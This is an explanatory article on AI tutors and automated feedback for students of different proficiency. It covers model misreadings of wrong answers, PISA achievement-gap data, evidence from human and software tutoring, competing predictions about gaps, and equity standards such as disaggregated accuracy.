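# AI Tutoring and Feedback for Students of Different Proficiency, and the Risk of Wider Achievement Gaps

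## AI tutors, automated feedback and the achievement gap

An AI tutor answers a student's questions, gives hints and talks through problems. It runs on a generative model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. Automated feedback is limited to commenting on or grading work the student has already done. Schools and universities have taken up both since ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. The hope is that every student can have something like a private tutor, but students who already do well may benefit most, which would widen the achievement gap between them and their weaker classmates.

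### One wrong answer

An eleven-year-old student asked to add 1/2 and 1/3 might write 2/5, adding the top numbers and then the bottom ones. The right answer is 5/6, because a half is three sixths and a third is two sixths.

The software first has to read her answer, which is trivial if she types it. If she photographs her exercise book, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, has to recognize the digits, fraction bars and crossings-out. If the model returns 5/6, the likely answer, instead of the 2/5 she wrote, the software tells her she is correct, and she goes on to the next exercise with her wrong rule confirmed.

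If the reading is right, the software has to work out what 2/5 shows about her knowledge. Teachers often see this answer, which comes from treating a fraction as two separate whole numbers. A tool that classifies it as a careless slip will tell her to check her adding. She will find that 1 + 1 is 2 and 2 + 3 is 5, and still not know what she did wrong.

Then comes the choice of reply. A full worked solution gets the homework done and may leave her rule where it was. "Find a common denominator" helps if she knows what a denominator is for. A better hint might be to ask whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. It is less, so she has added something to a half and ended up below a half, and she can see for herself that something is wrong. (With two different fractions her rule always fails in this way, since adding tops and bottoms gives a number somewhere between the two.)

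A classmate who is good at fractions could probably cope with a mistake at any of these points, because he knows what the answer should be and can ignore a bad reply or argue with it. She is much less able to do so, because the mistake is about something she doesn't know.

A chatbot usually does all of this in a single reply. The model need not record its diagnosis, so a teacher who reads the conversation has to infer it from the hint. Evaluators therefore tend to examine the tasks a tutor performs. Scale AI's *TutorBench*, a set of test conversations for AI models, covers adapting an explanation to the student, assessing a piece of work and giving feedback on it, and supporting active learning. Diagnosis also affects whether the evidence for human tutoring applies to AI. One-to-one teaching by people has a strong record, but *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from the National Student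 Support Accelerator at Stanford University, argues that this record applies to an AI model only if the model also keeps the student engaged, adapts the teaching, diagnoses misconceptions and responds to the student's cues, as human tutors do.

### Kinds of tool

Adaptive practice software, such as McGraw Hill's mathematics program ALEKS, is much older than the chatbots. It uses rules or statistics to choose exercises and hints. After each answer, it updates its estimate of which skills the student has mastered and picks the next problem accordingly. People wrote its explanations in advance, so it will not invent a false statement about fractions, but it cannot answer a question that no author foresaw. It can recognize 2/5 as the result of adding the tops and bottoms of two fractions only if a designer has listed that error.

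Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy, is an AI tutor as defined in the opening paragraph, because students can write anything to it and the model composes a reply on the spot. Tools that comment on writing do less. Grammarly began as one of them, underlining errors and suggesting changes without teaching a subject or holding a conversation. The two categories increasingly overlap as companies add generative models to older products, including Grammarly, so it is safer to classify a tool by what it does in a given lesson than by its name.

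A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can do any of these jobs, but it doesn't do them by default. Edtech Insiders, a newsletter on education technology, distinguishes a homework helper, which is meant to get to an answer, from a tutor, which leaves the student responsible for the thinking. Designers can make a model act more like a tutor. Potkalitsky's *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* describes a physics tutor at Harvard that had the correct solutions in advance and gave help one step at a time. The Stanford brief also separates out tools that work for the teacher, for instance by flagging students who are falling behind. It orders tutoring programs by how much human contact they keep, from those where a person leads every session to those where the student works with the software alone. In between is hybrid tutoring, in which software supplies the practice and a human tutor supports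 the student.

Most surveys of student use cover general-purpose chatbots. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, an average of 14% of 15-year-olds across its mostly wealthy member countries said in 2025 that they never or almost never used one for schoolwork, while about one in five used one almost every day. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported lower use among American teenagers in autumn 2025. They found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way. The two surveys used different questions and age groups, so their figures are only roughly comparable. In *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) found that 94% of 1,054 British undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work.

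### Proficiency, and the gap

Proficiency means how well a student currently performs in a subject, judged by tests, grades or the work itself. It can differ between subjects and change over time. A student who struggles with fractions may be the best reader in her year, and she may be good at fractions by June.

A struggling student is one whose measured proficiency is well below that of classmates or below the expected standard, and a student can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. In the 2025 round of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), in which the OECD tests 15-year-olds every few years, the average science score was 482 across OECD countries and 560 in Singapore. A student who scored 480 was therefore about average for the OECD but would be far behind in a typical Singapore classroom. The OECD's fixed standard is Level 2, which starts at 410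 points in science. A student at that level can explain a familiar event in simple terms and find the evidence for a claim in a graph. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, 26% of students in OECD countries fall short of Level 2 in science. One in five fall short in science, reading and mathematics, up from 16% in 2022 (OECD, 2026).

An achievement gap is a difference in measured attainment between two groups of students. Gaps by proficiency are usually measured between the 90th percentile, the score that a tenth of students exceed, and the 10th percentile, the score that a tenth fall below. Across the 35 OECD countries with comparable data, this gap in science was 259 points in 2025, the widest on record. It had grown by about 3 points since 2022 and by more than 15 since 2018. Scores at the 90th percentile had held steady since the series began in 2006, while those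 at the 10th had fallen to their lowest level. In mathematics, almost all students did worse than in 2022, but weaker students' scores fell more, so the gap grew by about 8 points.

The OECD estimates that 15-year-olds gain around 20 points in a year of schooling, but warns against using that rate to convert every score difference into years. The warning is fair, because a 259-point difference would convert to about thirteen years of schooling, more than most 15-year-olds have had.

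Education Week (2026) notes that the United States has the largest reading gap of all, and K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that it has widened by 50 points since 2015. These figures do not show that AI widened the gap. American gaps on several tests had stopped narrowing by about 2012, ten years before ChatGPT was released.

People often use "achievement gap" to mean the difference between students from rich and poor families, or between racial groups. These differences overlap with differences in proficiency but are not the same. In PISA 2025, 37% of disadvantaged students were low performers in science, against 12% of advantaged ones, so most disadvantaged students still reached Level 2. The OECD defines disadvantaged students as the quarter in each country who rank lowest on family background, so only a little over a third of all low performers can come from that group. Family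 background accounted for 12% of the variation in science scores within countries.

The two kinds of gap can move in opposite directions. Between 2022 and 2025, the gap in mathematics between strong and weak performers grew, while the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students shrank because the advantaged students' average fell by 14 points and the disadvantaged students' average did not change significantly. One possible explanation is that low-performing advantaged students lost the most ground. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students also narrowed in science, which the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) described as "obviously not progress."

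First language should also be distinguished from proficiency. A student who moved country last year may add fractions correctly but explain her method in halting English, and a tool that judges her mathematics by her English will give her work that is too easy. After the OECD adjusted for family background and the language spoken at home, immigrant students outscored non-immigrant students in science in 13 education systems. Race is also distinct from proficiency, since American test results show different averages for racial groups but wide overlap between them. A tool that responds worse to one racial group has a serious fault, but that is a different fault from failing weak students, and evidence of one does not establish the other.

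### Standard deviation, randomized trial, baseline score

Studies of tutors rarely use the same exam, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose a class averages 60 marks with an SD of 12. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of the class score between 48 and 72. A tutor that adds 3 marks has added 0.25 SD, which moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. In a class with an SD of 6 marks, the same 3 marks are 0.5 SD. A trial that enrolls only struggling students often has a narrow spread of scores, so its effect can look larger than that of a trial in mixed classes even if students learned just as much in both.

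In PISA 2025, students who did not use AI to draft their writing assignments scored higher than students who did. Drafting with a chatbot may have held the users back, or students who find writing hard may be more likely to use one. A survey cannot separate these explanations. Researchers need a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. If a school randomly gives an AI tutor to 100 of 200 students and tests everyone in June, the two groups should be alike except for the tutor and chance differences, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in scores to the tutor.

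A baseline score is a student's score before the tool is introduced, and researchers need it to measure how much each student gained. If one student goes from 40 to 50 marks and another from 70 to 78, the weaker student has gained more, even though her final score is lower. Researchers can also use baseline scores to sort students, say into a bottom third and a top third, and compare those with and without the tutor within each third. The comparison group is essential because some students land in the bottom third after a bad day and will do better next time without any help.

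### Two questions that come apart

Whether an AI tool works worse for struggling students than for strong ones is a separate question from whether its use widens the achievement gap, and the answers may differ.

An AI tutor can work worse for struggling students and still narrow the achievement gap. For example, a tutor might misread the work of one struggling student in five but only one strong student in twenty. If the strong students already knew most of the material, a term with the tutor might add only 2 marks to their scores, while the struggling students, who had more to learn, gain 5. The gap would then shrink by 3 marks.

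A tutor that reads everyone's work equally well can still widen the achievement gap if strong students use it more. For example, if it adds one mark for each hour of use, and strong students use it for six hours over the term while struggling students use it for two, the gap grows by four marks. Comparing the tutor's replies to the two groups would reveal nothing wrong with them. The struggling students are also two marks better off than they would have been without the tutor, so people who agree on all these figures can still disagree about whether the school should have bought it.

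## Three views of what AI tools will do to achievement gaps

Some people expect AI tools to widen achievement gaps, others expect them to narrow the gaps, and a third group thinks the effect depends on the teaching around the tools. Few people have written out the reasoning for their view step by step, and the steps of one argument often come from different people. Much of the evidence on all sides is older than ChatGPT, because people made similar predictions about tutoring software and free online courses.

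### The case for wider gaps

Those who expect wider gaps reason roughly like this:

1. AI models handle the work of struggling students less well than the work of strong ones.
2. Struggling students also get less out of the help on offer, because they use it less or use it less well.
3. Schools are adopting the tools before anyone has fixed either problem.
4. Strong students will therefore gain more than struggling ones, and the gap will grow.

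Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, found that all 11 vision-language models they tested described handwritten mathematics less accurately when it contained mistakes, and warned that "rushed integration" into classrooms could make existing gaps worse. The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, has also warned of wider disparities, according to City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. The union's reason was that the technology's developers are mostly young, white, male and without disabilities. That is a reason to expect differences by race, sex or disability rather than by proficiency.

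The claim that some students get less out of the help on offer has a longer record. In the early 2010s, universities began running massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone with an internet connection could take for free, and enthusiasts said they would democratize education. In *Democratizing Education?*, Hansen and Reich (2015) matched the home addresses of 164,198 American participants in 68 Harvard and MIT courses, offered between 2012 and 2014, to census data on their neighborhoods. Median household income in those neighborhoods averaged $69,641, about $12,000 above the national figure. For participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was about $23,000.

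Among enrolled students of all ages, those from richer neighborhoods were only slightly more likely to finish a course. The difference was larger among teenagers. Those with a college-educated parent had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate that classmates in the same course had if their parents had no degree. Hansen and Reich therefore distinguish a divide in access from a divide in use, following the sociologist Paul Attewell. The same pattern had appeared with ordinary computers in schools. In national surveys from 1996 and 2011, students at mostly affluent schools were more likely to use computers for simulations and modeling, while students at low-income schools were more likely to use them for drills.

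Hansen and Reich described two possible futures for a new learning technology. Everyone gains in both, but poorer students gain more in "Closing Gaps" and richer students gain more in "Rising Tide." They thought their data looked more like "Rising Tide," but cautioned that they had only observed who took part and could not show cause and effect. They also mentioned *Sesame Street* as a case that went the other way. Early studies suggested that better-off children watched more often and gained at least as much as others, but later researchers credited the program with narrowing a gap in school readiness.

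This is good evidence about who takes up a free offer, but weaker evidence about AI tutors in schools. It measures family background rather than proficiency. MOOC students also chose to enroll, often as adults. When a teacher sets aside half an hour of class for an AI tutor, students no longer choose whether to log in, though they can still choose how hard to work.

Adaptive practice software is a closer comparison, because students mostly use it at school. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) pooled 26 reports on such software in school mathematics. In studies of mixed classes, students who used the software scored 0.09 SD higher than students who had ordinary lessons. In studies of low achievers, users scored 0.42 SD lower. Where researchers had adjusted for students' earlier scores, users scored 0.04 SD higher in mixed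 classes and 0.18 SD lower among low achievers.

This result is much shakier than the averages suggest, though people still cite it as a sign that software fails weak students. The first comparison includes only two samples of low achievers, and the second only three. The result also depends on the statistical model. The difference between low achievers and other students was highly significant under a fixed-effect model, which assumes that the software has one true effect that every study measures with some error. It was not significant under a random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ from study to study and is more realistic for different programs in different schools. With random effects, the likely range for low achievers in the first comparison ran from 1.08 SD worse to 0.63 SD better, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

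Leite and six colleagues (2025) have since pooled 18 American studies of 11 tutoring systems. They found an average gain of 0.27 SD, with similar gains for low-achieving students and smaller gains in studies that included rural schools. These results for older software offer little support for the pessimists' view on proficiency, but they do not contradict Hansen and Reich's findings on family background.

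Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, suggest four places to look for reasons a tool that applies the same rules to everyone could still favor stronger students. They wrote before ChatGPT and did not predict that gaps would widen, but the mechanisms they describe fit the pessimists' case well.

AI tools can widen gaps first through the design of the product and the conditions in which students use it. A tutor that gives hints only in English shuts out students who read English poorly, and many families in the 2010s had slow internet, a shared computer or only a phone. The data can also widen gaps, because a program that learns to grade essays from teachers' marks will also learn the teachers' biases. The algorithms can too. Adaptive practice software moves every student on from a skill once its estimate of her mastery passes the same threshold.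 If its designers assume one learning speed, worked out from the pooled records of fast and slow learners, the software will overestimate a slow learner's progress and move her on too soon.

Finally, Holstein and Doroudi look at how people use the output. Two dashboards can present the same calculations differently. A teacher may give a student harder work if her dashboard leads her to question her low opinion of him, but she probably won't if it doesn't. A general chatbot has no mastery threshold unless someone adds one, but the other three routes apply to it as much as to older software.

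### The case for narrower gaps

The optimists start from human tutoring:

1. A good tutor working with one student, or very few, raises attainment substantially.
2. Most students who need a tutor don't have one, because tutors are expensive.
3. An AI tutor can do much of the same work for a few dollars a month.
4. Students who now go without will therefore gain most, and the gap will narrow.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, is the best-known advocate of using AI to tutor students who have no human tutor. City Journal argues that tools such as Khanmigo could help students who get no academic support at home catch up with those who do.

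In May 2023 Khan promoted the newly launched Khanmigo in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution." The title refers to a 1984 essay in which Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, wrote that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations (two sigma), which would take an average student to the 98th percentile. No school system could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked almost as well, and software developers have been trying to do so ever since.

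In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), Paul von Hippel, a policy researcher at the University of Texas, traced the number to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Anania and Burke randomly assigned children in grades 4, 5 and 8 to whole-class lessons, tutoring, or "mastery learning," in which a class is taught together but students get corrections and further tests. After three weeks, the tutored children outscored the whole-class group by about two standard deviations.

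But they had received much more than a tutor. Any tutored child who scored below 80% on a quiz (90% in Burke's study) got feedback and then a second quiz, which the whole-class group never had. The mastery-learning group, which had feedback and retesting but no tutors, finished 1.1 SD ahead of the whole-class group, so tutoring accounts for roughly 0.9 SD. The tutors had special training, and their sessions replaced ordinary lessons. The test covered only probability or map-making, which Anania and Burke picked because the children knew nothing about them. Students who start from zero on a narrow topic can improve quickly.

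Broader reviews give much smaller figures. In 1982, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik averaged 65 tutoring studies and found an effect of 0.33 SD. The effect was 0.84 SD on narrow tests that researchers wrote themselves and 0.27 SD on standardized tests. In 2020, Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan reviewed 96 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 SD, with no study reaching two standard deviations. Von Hippel concluded that a third of a standard deviation is typical for an intensive, well-designed program judged by a broad test. That would move an average student to about the 63rd percentile, which is still a large effect by the standards of education research. His article fed doubts about American districts' spending on tutoring after the pandemic, and Education Next, which had published it, later ran a defense, *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points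 to Tutoring*.

Reviews cited in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, by Gurung, Gao and colleagues, found that human tutoring particularly helps lower-performing students, which is why tutoring bears on achievement gaps. The quality of the tutoring also matters a great deal. Tutoring by certified teachers had an effect of 0.59 SD, against 0.21 SD for tutors without professional training. When four large districts bought private tutoring for disadvantaged students between 2008 and 2012, students got about half an hour a week on average, and only Chicago saw any gain, of 0.06 SD. Some Chicago high schools later hired Saga Education, whose tutors saw two students at a time for 45 minutes a day, and mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 SD. So an AI tutor that resembled the average tutor on the market would not help much.

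Few American students get tutoring like the Saga program's. In December 2022, the Department of Education surveyed about 1,000 public schools on high-dosage tutoring, which it defined as at least three sessions a week. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, reported an estimate from the survey that about 10% of public school students were receiving this tutoring, which can cost $4,000 or more per student each year. The true share may be lower because some schools may have counted unlimited online homework help, which students are free to ignore, and 13% of the schools offering high-dosage tutoring also said students had it only once or twice a week. Principals in the same survey thought 49% of their students were behind grade level.

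More schools have offered such tutoring since then. The share was 37% in December 2022, and NCES, the department's statistics agency, found that 46% offered it at some point in the 2023–24 school year. EdChoice's *A Kaleidoscope View of K–12 Tutoring in America* (2025) reports 42% for spring 2025. These are shares of schools, and a school that offers tutoring may give it to only a few of its students.

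Estimates for tutoring of any kind range from 15% to 35% of students, depending on who answers the question. In December 2022, parents in 15% of the households that the USC Schaeffer Center surveyed said their child had a tutor. In October 2025, 19% of parents told EdChoice, an organization that promotes school choice, that their child was receiving tutoring, and another 24% were looking for a tutor or planned to. In NAEP's *Experiences and Opportunities in Education*, a report from the federal testing program, 35% of fourth-graders said they had received tutoring in mathematics in 2023–24. They probably counted some help that their parents would not call tutoring.

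Weaker students get somewhat more tutoring than stronger ones. In the Schaeffer Center survey, 24% of students with grades of C or lower had a tutor, and lower-scoring fourth-graders reported tutoring more often than higher-scoring ones. But in a 2024 survey of over 20,000 parents, only 17 to 19% of students with the lowest grades had a tutor, slightly more than the share of students with mostly As and Bs, according to EdChoice. About four in ten parents of low-grade students without a tutor were very interested in getting one.

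If human tutoring already goes slightly more often to weaker students, an AI tutor for every child will also reach many strong students who had no tutor, so wider access will not narrow the gap by itself. Weaker students would have to gain more from the same tutor, or schools would have to give it to them first. The optimists' argument is stronger for gaps between richer and poorer families. Parents told EdChoice in 2025 that they would pay an average of $357 a month for tutoring, which many families cannot afford, while Khanmigo cost $9 a month when von Hippel wrote about it.

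Holstein and Doroudi also object that governments may treat a cheap tutor as an excuse to cut teachers or enlarge classes, and that poor schools will feel the most pressure to do so. An AI tutor could narrow the gap where students would otherwise have no tutor, and widen it where it replaces a person.

Before generative AI, the evidence on whether software could do a tutor's work depended on the test. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2017) reviewed 50 evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 SD, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th, but gains depended greatly on whether evaluators used locally written or standardized tests. Leite and colleagues' average of 0.27 SD is closer to the usual result for a human tutor, and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found almost no gain, between 0.01 and 0.09 SD. In spring 2024, von Hippel wrote that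 nobody had yet published evidence on how chatbots affected learning, and complained that they got lost when they tried to teach the Pythagorean theorem. Researchers have since run trials, and the models have improved greatly.

The strongest early evidence that AI helps weaker people most came from workplaces. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) reviews the main experiments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant trained on the conversations of a company's most successful customer-support agents raised novices' productivity most. Inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT reduced the differences between weaker and stronger professionals on writing tasks, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues found the same among consultants on tasks the model could do. The common explanation is that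 the AI passed on skills the best workers already had, so those workers had the least to gain.

An entrepreneurship trial in Kenya gave the opposite result. Otis and colleagues offered small-business owners an AI mentor, which had no effect on average because it helped owners who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it.

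These results are dated because the models involved are several generations old. A consultant who went wrong because the task was beyond the model might well get it right with a current one. The Kenyan result may be less dated, because even an excellent model has to base its advice on a short description from the user, who still has to decide which suggestion to follow.

Findings about workers may also not apply to students. A support agent who sends a customer a good reply has done her job even if AI wrote it, but a student who hands in a good answer may have learned nothing. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, also distinguish producing work from building skill. They compared grades from 2016 to 2025 at one American university in courses that relied on take-home work, which a chatbot can do, and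 courses that relied on closed-book exams and other live tasks. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the take-home courses showed no reliable change relative to the others, and the effect did not differ between students with weaker and stronger academic records. An earlier Israeli study by Hausman and colleagues found that grades did rise in take-home courses, mostly near the bottom quarter of the class. But take-home grades are a poor measure of learning, so a narrower spread of grades could mean only that weaker students handed in more work that wasn't theirs.

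Some optimists would want the tools even if gaps grew. City Journal argues that schools should let advanced students excel, and that banning AI in the name of equity would hold them back. It cites San Francisco, which in 2014 made all students take the same mathematics courses until the end of tenth grade, and says that many high achievers, including minority students, were later unprepared for science and engineering at college. Holstein and Doroudi take this objection seriously, but reply that people who work on AI in education may have to trade one goal against the other, and should do so deliberately rather than by default.

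### The case that it depends on the teaching

The third argument denies that there is a single effect to predict:

1. The same model can help struggling students or harm them, depending on how they use it.
2. Teachers, schools and designers can largely determine that use, by choosing what the software allows, who checks its output and who notices a student who is stuck.
3. Schools make these choices differently.
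4. AI tools therefore have no general effect on achievement gaps, and each school's choices decide what happens there.

Holstein and Doroudi come close to this view when they trace unequal results to how software and people interact. Gurung and colleagues apply the view by having human tutors approach weaker students while stronger ones work alone and ask for help. Dang and Nguyen have the most explicit theory of what decides the outcome. They attribute it to the judgement burden, the knowledge and effort a learner needs to tell good AI output from bad before learning from it. The burden depends on how much the output varies in quality and who has to check it.

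Weak students, like the girl with the fractions, have the most trouble spotting faults in an AI tutor's explanations because they don't understand the material. If a teacher checks the explanations first, both weak and strong students can rely on them, and the weak students have more to learn from them.

Dang and Nguyen use the idea to reconcile the workplace results. The support agents' assistant already reflected the best agents' judgement, so novices could use its suggestions largely unchanged. The Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves which open-ended advice to follow, and those with weaker businesses chose badly. The explanation is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the results. Customer support and small business in Kenya also differ in many other ways, including the consequences of a wrong choice.

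One study tested AI-generated study materials in a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, students received podcasts, question sheets and study guides that an AI program had made from the lecturer's materials and a teaching assistant had checked. The other half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Marks in the half with the AI materials were 2.34 out of 50 higher than the other half and the previous year's results would predict, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of the marks.

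This fits the theory but doesn't test it properly. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that, because no group received unchecked AI materials, they cannot tell whether the checking helped or whether any extra revision material would have done the same. Students may also have moved revision time from the unaided half to the aided half, which would lower marks in the first and raise them in the second. Each year had only 85 students, and they were different students each time.

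The judgement burden also leaves out a second danger, copying. In a high-school mathematics trial, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in practice but worse in a later exam without it, while a version with safeguards largely avoided the harm. Dang and Nguyen count this as a case in which the user had to decide how far to rely on the AI, but a student can lose out by copying even a correct solution. More accurate models will need less checking but will make copying more tempting. If copying is the bigger problem, having teachers check the output will help very little, and designers will need to stop the software from giving the answer away.

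The view that "it depends" is useful to a school only if the school knows what the effect depends on. How schools usually use AI tools also matters as much as how they could use them. If most schools hand out the software and leave students to use it on their own, people who hold this view should agree with the pessimists about most schools. Evidence from earlier technology gives some reason to worry. Holstein and Doroudi report that better-resourced schools with more privileged students tend to use technology in more innovative ways. Hansen and Reich describe the same pattern with free wikis, which affluent schools were more likely to use for solving problems together and low-income schools for delivering the teacher's content. If good teaching around AI is also more common in richer schools, AI could narrow gaps within those schools while widening the gap between them and poorer ones.

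### Where the three views part

The three groups could agree about a good deal if they had answers to seven questions.

1. **What does it mean to serve two students equally well?** A tutor might give both the same reply, or different replies from which both learn as much. A pessimist who compares replies and an optimist who compares test scores can both be right about the same tool.
2. **How well do models read weak work?** If new models still misread mistakes, the pessimists keep the first step of their argument. If the difference disappears, they have to rely on how students use the tools.
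3. **What does a model do when it learns that a student is weak?** Optimists assume that it will adapt its explanation to her, but it might instead expect less of her.
4. **Do struggling students use the tools, and for what?** A tutor that costs nothing is no help to a student who never opens it, and may harm one who opens it only for answers.
5. **Which students gain in controlled trials?** The pessimists need strong students to gain more, and the optimists need the reverse. Results that change with the way schools use the tools would favor the third view.
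6. **How much can teachers, human tutors and designers change?** If weaker students gain only when a person sits with them, schools will have to pay for that person, and much of the saving that makes AI attractive will go.
7. **How fast should schools adopt the tools?** Waiting costs little if the tools mostly help those who are already ahead. It costs a lot if they would help the half of American students whose principals think they are behind.

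## What equal service means and how differences are measured

Suppose a school gives an AI tutor to a whole year group. By June, the struggling students score 3 marks higher than they would have without it, and the strong students score 6 marks higher. Both groups have gained, but the gap between them is 3 marks wider than it would have been. Whether the tutor was equitable depends on how equity is defined.

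### What "equitable" could require

The least demanding standard is equal access, meaning that every student gets a login. A school could meet this standard even if half its students never opened the tutor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, most philosophers think that equal opportunity requires removing formal barriers, such as rules that exclude students by race, but that this is not enough. The philosopher Michael Walzer observed that a reading teacher's job is to teach children to read, not just to offer them the chance to learn.

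Equal accuracy is a stricter standard. The tutor must interpret both groups' answers correctly equally often and find the mistakes in them equally well. Developers can check this before any student uses the product, so it is a practical standard for buyers. The school's tutor might well meet it even if it widens the achievement gap, because strong students can learn more from an equally good hint.

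A third standard is equal learning gains, which the tutor misses by 3 marks. It misses by more if equity requires larger gains for students who are behind, which is what people mean when they hope AI will close gaps.

Another option is to count how many students reach a set threshold. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Debra Satz argue that justice requires an adequate education for everyone, meaning enough to deal with other citizens as equals. If the pass mark is 50 and struggling students move from 48 to 51, the tutor has done well by this standard, even if the gap between them and stronger students has grown.

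Joyce (2023), in *Prioritizing Improvement Among Disadvantaged Students in Principle and in Practice*, argues that American education policy tries to raise everyone's results and narrow gaps with a method suited only to the first goal. The government pays for trials that identify programs with a good average effect and encourages all schools to use them. But a program that works on average may help advantaged students as much as disadvantaged ones, or more. Over about two decades of this policy, results improved across groups, but the gaps stayed largely intact. Joyce would focus research on what holds disadvantaged students back in particular places, even if overall results rise less.

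Joyce writes about social disadvantage, and a gap between strong and weak students is less obviously unfair in itself. John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social class. A gap between equally able rich and poor children violates that principle, but a gap between more and less able children does not. Education Next's *Doing Educational Equity Right* similarly advises policymakers to close gaps between richer and poorer students and leave alone those between high and low achievers. Other philosophers, including Richard Arneson and Matthew Clayton, object that people don't choose their talents, just as they don't choose their parents.

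Schools can't apply Rawls's distinction very precisely, because a student's potential is hard to know even after years of schooling. A student who can't add fractions may lack ability, or she may have had a bad teacher the year her class covered them. A school that ignores a growing gap in proficiency is probably also ignoring some effects of poverty and poor teaching.

### The leveling-down objection

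Withdrawing the tutor would shrink the gap by 3 marks, but the struggling students would lose 3 marks and the strong ones 6, so nobody would be better off. If equality were all that mattered, the school should withdraw it anyway. This is the leveling-down objection to valuing only equality. Crooked Timber's *Educational Equity and Educational Equality* (2009), a post on an academic blog, gives an extreme version, in which making everyone's achievement equal would require lobotomies for the able children because some children have very low cognitive capacity. Anderson's version is that developing a talent is good for the person who has it and for the people it serves.

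Brighouse and Swift (2009), in *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, accept that a strict principle of equality favors leveling down, but they reply that nobody has to hold that principle alone. They rank at least two values above equality in education: improving the lives of those with the worst prospects, and close relationships between parents and children. They would reject compulsory schooling for twelve hours a day, fifty weeks a year, even if it produced equal results, because families would hardly see each other. Their concern for those with the worst prospects would also lead them to keep the school's tutor, since struggling students there learn more with it.

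They would still count the wider gap as a drawback, and ask why the struggling students could get their 3 marks only if the strong students got 6. Often the school could help struggling students in another way, such as by giving them longer sessions or having a teacher sit with them. Brighouse and Swift also imagine a school system that receives unexpected money when every child already has an adequate education. They think fairness is a reason to spend it on children with below-average prospects, though other reasons may outweigh it. A cheap AI tutor is much like that unexpected money.

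*Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) disputes their reply, arguing that treating equality as one value among several is inadequate. One difficulty is that anyone who gives equality some weight has to explain why a very large cut in inequality would never justify a small loss for everyone.

Another argument for leveling down doesn't start from equality. Education is partly a positional good, meaning its value to one person depends on how much others have. If a college admits a fixed number of applicants and the tutor raises its cut-off by 5 marks, a student who gained only 3 marks is now 2 marks further from a place. As *Priority and Position* explains, the only way to make the worse-off better off with positional goods is to make the better-off worse off, so someone who cares only about the worst-off could support leveling down. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational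 Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, replies that this argument fails on its own terms and distracts from the benefits of education that aren't positional.

The disagreement is about how much a mark's value depends on beating other people. A student who understands fractions can follow a recipe or check the interest on a loan, and she loses nothing if her classmates can do it too. In an entrance exam for a selective university, a mark's value depends almost entirely on outscoring other applicants. A tutor that helps everyone but helps strong students more is therefore easier to defend for primary arithmetic than for entrance exam preparation.

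### Accuracy for each group

Suppose a model reads correct answers with 90% accuracy and answers that contain errors with 80% accuracy. If 30% of the answers in a test set contain errors, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%. A developer who publishes only that figure hides the 10-point difference. Disaggregated accuracy is accuracy reported separately for each group, here 90% and 80%.

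The 10-point difference is between kinds of answer, and every student gives some of each, so the difference between students is smaller. What it means for three students depends on how often they make mistakes:

| Student's answers that contain errors | Overall accuracy for this student | Answers misread, out of 100 | Wrong answers misread, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 11 | 2 |
| 30% | 87% | 13 | 6 |
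| 60% | 84% | 16 | 12 |

The software's accuracy differs by only 5 points between the strongest and weakest of these students. But it misreads 12 of the weakest student's wrong answers and 2 of the strongest's, and these are the misreadings that can leave a mistake uncorrected. The 5-point gap is a fair summary if the software only transcribes homework, but the sixfold difference matters more if it decides who needs help.

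Evaluators also have to control for problem difficulty. Harder problems produce more mistakes and probably messier drawings, so a model might do badly on wrong answers simply because they tend to come from harder problems. Lucy and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same problem, and the difference remained.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's marks are too high or too low, which matters for grading. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two university computer-science exams, therefore reports two figures. The mean absolute error is the average size of the grader's mistakes, whether too high or too low. The bias is the average with the signs left in, so errors above and below the teacher's marks cancel out. A grader that gives every student one mark too few has the same mean absolute error as one that gives half the class one mark too many and the other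 half one mark too few, but only the first has a bias.

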